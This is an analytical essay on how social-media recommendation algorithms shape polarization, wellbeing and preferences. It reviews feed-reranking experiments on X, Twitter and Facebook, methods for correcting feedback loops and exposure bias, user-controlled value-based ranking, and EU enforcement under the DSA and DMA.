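Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many things at once, including how many news posts, activists and strangers people see. A browser extension can change one kind of post and leave the rest in place. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used one on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, again without the platform's help (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*).

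Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure. When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post expressing at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. The server returned a reordered feed in about three seconds.

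The study lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. The study had two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Participants then rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

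| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth when asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger when asked within the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

After the study, the 95% interval for the effect on warmth was 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for people shown fewer hostile posts and −4.8 to −0.2 degrees for people shown more. The researchers compare the size of these shifts to about three years of the usual rise in affective polarization in the United States. The two effects were similar in size even though one treatment changed exposure far more than the other, so these results give no simple rule for predicting an effect from the number of posts.

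This result does not contradict the null finding on polarization in the X feed experiment. X's ranking raised the share of conservative posts by a few points and changed much else, whereas the extension targeted the posts most likely to create hostility and nearly eliminated them from one group's feeds. The extension experiment also included only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social posts, which excluded about a quarter of those screened.

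Ten days is too short to learn much about a loop. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted. The evidence on engagement is mixed. The preprint found no significant effect on time spent or likes, but in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

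*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment of the same kind. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using five alternative rankings that promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, replaced political posts or added news. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer. The study's overall index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant change.

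The study also shows how many participants a long test can lose. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses. Dropout did not differ detectably between the groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but people who keep such software running for months may not be typical users.

Stray and colleagues cite earlier industry research that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so they suspect that six months was long enough to capture its settled effect. That effect would reflect only how users adapt, because the platforms' models still learned mostly from people without the extension and creators still made content for the ordinary ranking. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would adapt to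 it. Only a platform could test that prediction, by changing the feeds of whole communities.

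## Judging whether users are worse off

An experiment can show that a boost changed what people saw or thought without showing that it left anyone worse off. The sleep-reminder campaign, for example, increased late-night use. An operator that judges by viewing time would call this a success, while the campaign's planners would call it a failure. The viewers may have enjoyed the extra videos or regretted them the next morning, and an investigator couldn't tell which from the logs. Similarly, X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction, but that doesn't by itself mean they were harmed. An investigator has to choose a measure of well-being before calling a change harmful.

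### Five yardsticks

| Yardstick | What the investigator records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, replies, viewing time | Why people reacted, and whether they were glad they did |
| Retention | Whether people come back | People who stay out of habit or because their friends are there |
| Stated preference for single posts | Whether users want more posts like this one | Effects that build up over many posts |
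| Declared values | What matters to users in life | Whether they want to read about it |
| Wellbeing measured later | Mood, sleep or satisfaction after some weeks | Small effects, and which posts caused them |

Milli and colleagues note that platforms often use retention to choose between ranking rules. Retention is a better guide than clicks when a feed annoys people so much that they leave, but people can keep using something they would rather use less. In Britain, nine in ten people say they use social media and almost half want to cut back, according to YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies*. A platform that relied on retention would count most of these people as satisfied. In the same survey, 43% said the drawbacks of social media outweigh the benefits, and 22% said the opposite.

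Declared values have a different weakness, because they may not match what a person wants from an app. For example, a nurse who values caring for others above everything else may open an app to watch motor racing, and a feed full of posts about caring would not suit her.

Later wellbeing is closest to what most people mean by being better off, but detecting a feed's effect on it can take a large experiment. So much else affects a person's mood that the feed's contribution is likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 390 people in each group. For a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it needs about 6,300.

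### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement-based feed by comparing it with what 806 users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the top of each person's ranked timeline and covered the page while doing so, so that nobody read the tweets beforehand. Participants then answered questions about tweets from their ranked and chronological timelines, mixed in random order.

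The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Participants' judgement | Ranked timeline relative to chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
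| Reader's feelings toward the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings toward their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

Judged by users' stated preferences, the ranked timeline was slightly better than the chronological one overall but worse for political tweets. Ranking also made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets it did better on engagement but worse on stated preference. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 26 outcomes. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets' anger, partisanship and hostility in place of the participants.

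The readers' feelings are weaker evidence of harm. Participants reported them immediately after each tweet, and irritation can pass. The three-month Meta experiment found no clear effect on affective polarization. The Twitter study also made people consider every tweet, including ones they disliked and could normally have scrolled past. Its participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

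Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each user valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked timeline, and its readers felt happier.

But most of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference reduced users' exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may deliberately favour their own political side but not their own race or religion.

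The risk may be smaller with more tweets to choose from. Each of these timelines drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm for engagement. Courteous tweets from the other side may have been too rare to be selected. In a further test, the researchers broke ties between tweets a user valued equally by choosing the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without increasing exposure to the user's own side.

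Stated preference also reflects only what the reader wants. If someone enjoys a cruel joke about the other party and asks for more, the joke counts as good for that reader, even if it harms the people it mocks.

### Declared values and angry replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used broader answers about what people care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. The researchers measured how important each person considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. They used a language model to estimate which of these values each post expressed, and a regression to estimate how much more or less likely the algorithm was to promote posts that expressed them.

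The study then compared each person's ranking of the values with the algorithm's, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose there were only five values, and a woman ranked them caring, nature, tradition, security, dominance. If the algorithm favoured tradition most, then security, nature, dominance and caring, the differences would be 4, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 26, so ρ would be 1 − 156/120, or −0.3.

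| Compared with users' declared values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify the posts from those accounts that matched their values less well. The average correlation between value match and amplification was −0.150. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero and changed sign in the replication, so the safest reading is that amplification was misaligned with Democrats' values and roughly unrelated to Republicans'.

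These correlations are modest and describe only what the algorithm changed in people's feeds. A feed can still match its user's values fairly well if it starts from well-matched accounts and the algorithm shifts it slightly away from those values. The amplification estimates also seem to pool many users. If so, the correlations measure how well a shared shift suits each person, and can't show that the algorithm learned to shift a feed against any individual's values. The shift favoured values such as following rules, social order and tradition over caring and concern for nature, which would itself suit Republicans better on average.

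Epstein and colleagues propose that the misalignment comes from angry replies. For example, a Democrat replies angrily to a post that offends her. The system treats her reply as a strong sign of interest and shows her more posts of that kind. She argues with some of those too, so it shows her even more. Piccardi and colleagues describe a more familiar loop, in which people engage with posts they agree with and the feed shows them more of those.

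Both loops could run at once, and the weights would affect which one dominates. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement in the study, but Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If all the other engagement had been likes, and the model's predictions matched these frequencies, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the weighted total. With the tenfold weighting in X's August 2026 code, they would supply about 42%.

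There is little direct evidence for the angry loop. The analysis of personal engagement rests on 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65 replies, split between the two parties. People's likes and reposts matched their values well, so Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes too far in reporting that people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. Epstein told 404 Media that the partisan gap might arise because X carries more right-wing content, or because Democrats are more inclined to argue with it. A deliberate political boost could also produce a gap. The researchers say the loop still needs a causal test.

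If the loop exists, it is a fault in learning, because the system treats a complaint as a request. The loop would also serve an outside goal if the operator knew about it and kept the high weight because arguments hold people's attention.

### X's answer and how to test it

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded the day after the study came out. According to 404 Media, he confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said "This is no longer true". He called the reply predictor the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke) and said X had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. He said that in July X gave the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

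This is better evidence for the loop than 65 replies are, because it comes from someone who helped run the system. It is much less certain that X has fixed the loop, because Bier published no data. In his July announcement, quoted by Engadget, he presented the change as a way to bring friends back into people's replies.

The change in the code is smaller than "15x" suggests. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X adds 15 to the reply weight for mutuals' original posts instead of multiplying it by 15, so the weight only quadruples. For strangers' posts, a reply still has ten times the weight of a like. The following table scores three invented posts using the August weights for likes and replies and the 25% reduction for accounts the user doesn't follow.

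| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's provocation | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Friend's holiday photos | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Friend's political rant | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.205 | 0.805 |

The photos move above the stranger's provocation, as X intended. But the friend's rant gains the most, because the system still doesn't distinguish angry replies from friendly ones.

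A tenfold fall in ragebait would also require friends' posts to replace many other posts. In the blogger thezvi's feed, the share of posts from accounts he didn't follow was only about 14% lower after the July change than in April. If ragebait had been spread evenly among those posts, it would have fallen by about 14% too. This is only one account, and ragebait could keep declining as people see and answer less of it, but the evidence doesn't support Bier's figure. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* adds that its writer had not noticed the improvement, though that is also one person's impression.

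X could settle the matter by randomly giving some users the higher weight for friends' posts and others the normal one, training a separate model for each group, and counting posts that meet a definition of ragebait fixed in advance. It should also ask users whether they want to see the posts, since a feed could contain less ragebait and still be worse.

Outsiders could repeat the 2024 study with the same methods and see whether the Democrats' correlation has risen from −0.229. This would show whether the feed has improved but not why, because X has changed many other things and an election was under way in 2024. Even a small panel could test the claim of a tenfold drop in ragebait if it had collected feeds before July. If ragebait had made up 10% of posts, 50 people with 100 posts each before and after the change would have had about 500 ragebait posts before it and, if the claim is true,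 about 50 afterwards.

To test the loop, researchers could recruit people who often argue on X and ask a random half to keep reading as usual but stop replying to posts that annoy them. If the loop is still active, that half should gradually see fewer such posts than the others. TechNews reported that Musk promised an outside review of X's running system. That review could confirm that the new weight is in use, but not that it works.

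### The case for trusting behaviour

Many economists give more weight to what people choose than to what they say, with some reason. Survey respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, so they may describe the person they would like to be or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches football may lack self-control, or may have learned that he finds most documentaries dull.

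Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared actual and ideal preferences in an experiment. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of a set of news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train two models, one to predict each preference from a person's reactions to other articles. Another 6,488 people then received a recommendation chosen by one of the models or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

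| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

These results don't fully support the title's claim. People got more enjoyment from the articles they were drawn to, and enjoyment is part of being well off. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, and someone may say that such tips made them better off because tips are meant to do that. Nobody checked a month later whether they had saved any money. Each participant also read only one article, and had to read it whether or not they had chosen to, so the experiment can't show who would still be using the service after a year.

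The result that best supports using behaviour is that both models did better than chance on every measure, including whether people felt better off. People's reactions to articles contained enough information to predict both their ideals and their temptations. In the X study, likes and reposts also matched people's values, and only replies did not. The problem may therefore be how a system interprets particular actions rather than its use of behaviour.

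Many of the heaviest users also say they like algorithmic feeds. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans as a whole prefer chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. In a separate YouGov survey, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%. A rule that imposed chronological feeds on everyone to respect users' wishes would override the stated preference of many of the people who know algorithmic feeds best.

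The heavy users' answers do not show that the algorithm is good for them. People who like algorithmic feeds probably use them more, and people may also have come to like them through long use. People can also prefer a type of feed without wanting everything in it, as the Twitter audit found with political tweets.

Operators can use behaviour and surveys together. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 specialists from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. An investigator can report disagreement between measures as a finding. The evidence that Twitter's ranking in 2023 made users worse off is fairly good for political tweets, where users' feelings and stated wishes agree, but weak for the feed as a whole, which users slightly preferred. Judging by users' declared values may lead to a different conclusion again, since Jahanbakhsh,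 Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that feeds ranked by those values differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

### When the system changes the preferences it is judged by

All these comparisons use users' preferences as an independent standard, but those preferences aren't independent if the recommender has changed them. Suppose a feed slowly changes a gardener's tastes until he wants political arguments all day, and then supplies them. He clicks, stays, and says he likes what he sees, so the feed would look successful by engagement, retention and stated preference.

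Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such changes in users' preferences before an operator deploys a new system. A neural network learns to estimate each person's current preferences from a history of the items they saw and the ones they chose, and a fixed rule converts those preferences into a predicted choice. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the method has the recommender pick a list of items, predicts the user's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats. An operator can then compare the preferences predicted under several recommenders.

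A forecast doesn't say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore define some changes as "safe", meaning that they trust them not to be especially harmful, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

gap = Σₜ E[value of chosen items under current preferences − value of the same items under reference preferences]

The sum runs over time steps, and E means the average over possible choices. If the gardener now values an argument at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 under the reference preferences, each argument adds 0.7 to the gap.

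They compare the user's preferences with two references. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. The second is the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. They call the changes that would occur under that recommender "natural" shifts.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect the system to serve well. Some recommenders considered only the next choice, while others used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. The penalised versions also had to choose items that would suit users under both reference preferences. The table shows the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences.

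| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run engagement, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-run engagement scored best when judged by users' current preferences, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes.

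These results show that the method can work, but they aren't evidence that real platforms manipulate people in this way. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would gain by changing users' tastes. They also assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, which nobody knows exactly for real users. When they replaced the true preferences with the network's estimates, the order of the recommenders stayed the same, but one unpenalised recommender's combined score across the three columns was estimated at 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. An operator relying on that estimate would have thought the recommender much safer than it was.

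The choice of reference matters even more. Suppose a man's liking for betting videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over a year of using a recommender. The size of the gap depends on what we compare him with.

| Reference | Liking for betting videos | Gap per video |
|---|---|---|
| His initial preferences | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A random feed, with few betting videos in the catalogue | 0.3 | 0.5 |
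| A random feed, after a sponsor has filled the catalogue with betting videos | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Initial preferences are an easy standard to understand, but judging users by them treats all learning as suspect. The gap would also be 0.6 if the videos were about chess, although few people would call a new interest in chess harmful. In the simulation, the penalised long-run recommender ended up choosing items that suited users' old preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. For someone who has used a platform for years, the "initial" preferences may also include the effects of earlier boosts.

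The random recommender allows for change, but calling it "natural" overstates how closely it matches life without a recommender. People would then search, ask friends and follow what interested them, rather than watch randomly chosen items. A random feed also reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If a sponsor has flooded it, as in the last row of the table, the reference moves toward the sponsor's goal and the gap nearly disappears. Carroll and colleagues describe a better ideal, a user who could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect data from such a person. They acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so it will flag some harmless changes. The betting example shows that it can also miss harmful ones.

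When the suspected cause is a particular boost, a randomised control group that never had the boost is a better reference. It shows how real people's tastes developed without the boost, as long as the model serving that group did not learn from clicks influenced by the boost. The investigator can ask people from both groups to rate samples of both feeds without telling them which is which. If both groups prefer the feed without the boost, the case for harm is strong, because it holds whichever group's tastes are used to judge. If both prefer the boosted feed, the boost probably helped people find something they like.

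Each group may instead prefer the feed it is used to. The investigator then can't tell from preferences whether users are worse off, and needs a measure that doesn't depend on taste. For the betting videos, that could be how much money people in each group lost.

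## Correcting the loop and checking the correction

The right correction depends on what caused the shift. Cleaning the training data won't stop a recommender from promoting a sponsor's items while the operator keeps boosting them. Even after the boost ends, the recommender may go on showing too many of those items if it keeps training on the clicks the boost produced.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
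|---|---|---|
| Users' responses are missing or out of date | Repair the logging and retrain | Any boost |
| The model mistakes promotion for popularity | Label boosted showings, then exclude or reweight them | The boost itself |
| The ranking serves a goal that the operator should drop or limit | Change the action weights or the training label, or cap promoted exposure | What the model has already learned |
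| Users want different things from the feed | Let them choose how it ranks items | The pool of items the operator supplies |

### Exposure correction, step by step

Suppose a service promotes item A by giving it 900 of 1,000 slots and gives the other 100 to item B. A gets 45 clicks and B gets 6.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 45 | 6 |
| Clicks per showing | 5% | 6% |
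| Chance of filling a slot | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight of each click | 1.11 | 10 |
| Weighted clicks | 50 | 60 |

In a system that counts clicks, A leads by more than seven to one. Dividing clicks by showings reverses the order. The last three rows show the same reversal using inverse probability weighting, which counts each click as one divided by the item's chance of being shown. The weighted totals estimate how many clicks each item would have received if it had filled all 1,000 slots.

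The weights add nothing to the rates in this example, but they are useful when some users are more likely than others to see an item. Suppose the service shows a video to 90 of its 100 fans and to 10 of 100 other people. Of the people who see it, 10% of the fans click and nobody else does, so the video gets 9 clicks from 100 showings, a rate of 9%. Weighting divides the 9 clicks by 0.9, the fans' chance of seeing the video. This gives 10 clicks across all 200 people, or 5%, which is the true average.

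The log has to record each item's chance of appearing with the boost on. If A and B each had a 0.5 chance without the boost, and the log recorded that figure instead, the weighted totals would be 90 and 12, and the effect of the promotion would again look like popularity.

Weighting can't help with an item that the service never shows, because there are no clicks to weight. Items that appear rarely give very noisy results. If an item has a 0.1% chance of filling each slot, it will appear about once in 1,000 slots. A click on that one showing would count as 1,000 clicks, and without a click the item's estimated click rate would be zero. Even B's rate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so the one-point gap between A and B could easily be chance. To detect a real gap of that size reliably, the service would need to show each item about 8,200 times.

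An operator can limit the weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. Exploration is better where the service can tolerate it. If every item has at least a 1% chance of appearing, no click has a weight above 100.

### Labelling what the boost produced

Excluding boosted showings is simpler than weighting them, but the engineer has to remove both the showings and the clicks they produced. Suppose 800 of A's 900 showings, and 40 of its clicks, happened only because of the boost. Removing both leaves 5 clicks from 100 showings, which is still 5%. If the engineer removes only the clicks, A's rate falls to 0.6% and the system rarely shows it.

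The operator also has to rank each feed with and without the boost and record both results, so that it knows which showings the boost caused. Exclusion makes most sense when people respond differently to promoted items, for example because they appear in a large banner. Otherwise reweighting is usually better, because it keeps what the system learned from the extra showings. For example, the platform may have learned something true about its viewers from the sleep-reminder boost that outlasted its campaign.

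*Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Bozal and colleagues, 2019) simulated a system that showed one user two of five options at a time and always included the user's third favourite. After 10,000 choices, a model that ignored which options had been shown greatly overestimated the user's preference for the promoted option, while a model that took each pair into account did not.

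An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that, offered all five options, the user would pick them 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the time. If the third option appears in every pair, and each of the others appears beside it equally often, the user will pick it about 52% of the time. Treating that figure as the user's preference would overstate it by a factor of 2.6. The simulation demonstrates the effect clearly, but its user had fixed tastes, always chose something and ignored an option's position.

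### The causal adjustment of 2022

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) adapted inverse probability weighting to systems that retrain repeatedly, and called the method "causal adjustment for feedback loops" (CAFL). In their model, past responses affect the next recommendations only through the system's current estimates of what users like. The operator has those estimates, so it can calculate the chance of each recommendation and weight the response accordingly.

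Many services never recommend an item to the same person twice. Once someone has seen the item, its chance of appearing is zero and ordinary weighting breaks down. CAFL fills the gap with that person's response from the time when the system could still recommend the item. This works under three assumptions:

- Recommending an item does not change how people respond to other items, or how other people respond, at the same step.
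- A person would respond to an item in the same way at any time.
- Every item has had some chance of reaching every user at some point.

Real feeds can violate all three assumptions. A very funny video can make the next one seem dull, people's tastes change, and many items never get past the candidate search. Krauth and colleagues describe an extension for changing tastes but did not test it.

The evidence for CAFL comes entirely from simulations. In one, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. A simpler correction that gave popular items less weight reduced it only to 1.99. In two other simulations, CAFL again improved predictions, although training on randomly chosen items usually worked better.

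More accurate predictions did not always mean more variety. In a simulation based on the one by Chaney and colleagues, CAFL made users' recommendations more alike, and so did training on random items. An operator that wants variety should measure it separately from accuracy.

### The objective survives the correction

Exposure correction repairs what the system learns without changing what the operator uses that knowledge for. Krauth and colleagues point out that operators separately set the rule for turning estimates into recommendations, and that this rule "can target different goals".

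Suppose the service earns €2 from a click on A and €1 from a click on B. At the corrected click rates, showing A earns 10 cents on average and showing B earns 6 cents. A system built to maximise revenue will show A, even though it now has a better estimate of how much people like B. Similarly, exposure correction in the car-video model stopped the boost from compounding but did not remove its immediate effect.

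To remove the goal, the operator has to change the objective. If the service takes the commission out of its score, B comes first. If the problem is the training label, the operator has to predict a different outcome, such as whether people say a video was worth their time instead of how long they watched. Switching labels can be slow, because few people answer surveys and the old logs don't contain the new label. Changing the weights may also do less than expected, as Li and Gao found when they rebuilt Twitter's ranking.

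A cap suits an operator that has a good reason to keep some promotion, such as a public health campaign. Its effect depends on how the operator defines it:

- **Slots or attention.** A promoted item at the top of a feed draws more attention than one at the bottom, so a cap that counts only slots can allow very different amounts of exposure.
- **Each user or the average.** An average of 5% could mean that one user in five gets a feed that is a quarter promotion.
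- **Promoted placements or the whole category.** In the car-video model, the boost never directly supplied more than 2.5% of the feed, yet cars went from 50% to 70% in ten rounds. A 5% cap on promoted placements would not have stopped this, because the rest of the increase came through the ordinary ranking.

Capping the whole category would have stopped the rise, but it would also have held back car videos that people wanted. It is usually better to cap only the promoted placements and not count clicks on them as evidence of popularity.

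### Letting users rank their own feeds

No single set of weights will suit users who want different things. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tested a way for people on X to rank posts by their own values. A language model rated each post from 0 to 6 on 19 basic values. Each rating was multiplied by that value's weight, between −1 and 1, and the results were added to give the post's score. With a weight of 1 for tradition and 0.25 for personal security, a post rated 2 for tradition and 4 for personal security would score 3.

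The first experiment, in March 2025, had 141 American participants. A browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feeds, and a questionnaire identified the values most important to them. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly. They picked the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Among values tested with at least ten participants, the rate ranged from 94% for obeying rules to 47% for respect.

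In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed 63.4% of the time overall, with a rate of 72.6% among those who changed one slider and 61.5% among those who changed more than one. So people could tell that the controls did something, but the effect was harder to identify when they used several.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the orders they created had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. This conclusion goes a little too far, because X had already chosen the roughly 200 posts that participants reordered, and the correlation doesn't measure how well that selection suited them.

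People's slider settings also correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), which is a good reason to ask what someone wants in a feed instead of inferring it from their values in life. The experiments don't show whether anyone would prefer the feed after a month or be better off with it, because they measured whether people recognised a feed, and each participant used the controls in a single session.

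A platform could do more than a browser extension because it can also apply the user's choice to the candidate search. If the choice changes only the final order, a boost that fills the candidate pool with sponsored posts will still affect the feed under every setting. The choice also has little effect if the app adds promoted posts afterwards, hides the control or returns to the default whenever it restarts.

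### What EU law requires

Two EU laws cover much of this. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with how platforms treat their users, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with how the largest technology companies treat other businesses.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain in plain language the main factors behind recommendations and any options for changing them |
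| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess the risks their systems create, for example to elections or mental health, and take effective measures against them |
| DSA, Article 38 | The same platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests |
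| DMA, Article 6(5) | Companies the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" | Rank their own services no more favourably than similar services from others |

None of these rules bans external objectives in general. A feed without profiling can still show everyone the same sponsored posts, and the law doesn't require platforms to make it the default. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that can pull a platform's recommendations away from independent advice, including advertising, engagement and ideological influence. It concludes that the DMA limits how gatekeepers design recommenders but does not regulate their power over recommendations as such.

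The self-preferencing rule had produced the clearest result by late 2026. On 23 July the European Commission decided that Google Search favoured its parent company's own services, including shopping comparison, flights, hotels and sports results. It fined Google €460 million and gave it 60 days to end the practice, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, put the fine at 0.13% of the parent company's turnover, or about half a day's revenue. The threat of further penalties is more serious, because they can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay and at that rate would exceed the fine within ten days.

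The case also shows that an operator's own assurance can be weak evidence. The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), records that Google claimed in both 2024 and 2025 that its existing measures complied. By 8 September 2026, Google had introduced a new remedy and warned that the remedy made search worse. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind that warning came from Google. Google may be right, but it has an obvious interest in the warning being believed.

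Disputes over whether a correction worked can last for years. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for disadvantaging rival shopping-comparison sites, and Google has since had to argue before a tribunal that its changes ended the practice, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*.

Enforcement of the duty to assess and reduce risks had not gone as far. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed at both, because its "For You" feed can keep showing people videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Part of the Commission's complaint is that TikTok's system misreads feedback. When someone keeps watching distressing videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", in words quoted by Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed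 Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). TikTok disputes the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission had also raised concerns about TikTok's addictive design in February and its protection of minors in July (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). In July it also objected to addictive features on Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). Investigators therefore don't yet have a final decision on TikTok's feed that shows what an adequate correction would look like.

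### How to check a correction

The periods below are rules of thumb. They allow for the sleep-reminder boost's effect on night use, which was still visible after eight weeks, and for the industry finding that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.

1. **Set the test in advance.** Write down the diagnosis, the baseline, the measure of exposure and the largest remaining shift that would be acceptable. Choose a measure of user welfare too.
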